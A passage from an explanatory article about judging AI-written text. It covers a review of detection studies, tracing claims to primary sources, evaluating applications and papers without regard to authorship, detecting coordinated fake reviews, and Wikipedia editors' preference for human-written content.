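LLMs also make false evidence easier to produce. A search may turn up several AI-written pages that repeat the same invention, and a reader who counts them as separate sources will become more confident in a mistake. A better check is to trace the claim to someone in a position to know, such as the company, court or researcher concerned. Teaching people to do this takes more work than telling them to "check the facts".

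Fact-checking also cannot show whether a message is sincere, because an apology written by ChatGPT may contain no false statements. If the recipient cares whether the sender thought about the apology, the most direct check is to talk to the sender.

### When authorship does not matter

Ramos ends the review of 30 detection studies by asking whether the ability to tell AI writing from human writing should still matter to how people evaluate or trust content. The reason for asking is clearest with texts that committees use to judge applicants. In the studies of such texts and of academic writing, readers were right about 58% of the time, and they often rated the AI documents higher than the human ones. A committee that rewards fine prose may therefore already be rewarding AI use without knowing it.

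Ramos proposes that readers stop rewarding good prose. A committee should judge a personal statement only on the facts it gives about what the applicant has done, which the committee can verify. Rich applicants could pay for editing long before ChatGPT, so AI may make the competition fairer for people with less money or weaker English. A scientific paper's methods and results also need the same scrutiny whoever polished the sentences.

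Judging a text without regard to who wrote it works well when readers can assess the text itself. They can check whether a bus timetable is right, and a reader who enjoyed a story loses nothing by misjudging its author. It works less well when readers depend on work they can't see. A reviewer of a paper with sixty references will check a few and assume that the author has read the rest. If an LLM may have supplied them, that assumption is weaker, and the reviewer should check more. Knowing who wrote the paper helps the reviewer decide how much to verify, even though the standard for a good paper stays the same.

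Ramos also makes an exception for deception, such as fake customer reviews and coordinated social media campaigns. False authorship is part of the deception in these cases, because a hundred invented diners look like a hundred independent opinions. Someone studying a single review has little chance of spotting this. The review site is far better placed to detect it, because it can see that the accounts opened on the same day or post at the same speed.

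Some people also value human authorship for its own sake. Barkeep49, a Wikipedia editor, told Adair that it is important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans", and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle whether that preference is right. A community can write its own rule, as Wikipedia did, or readers who share the preference can choose publications that disclose how they use AI, and neither approach requires readers to inspect every paragraph.
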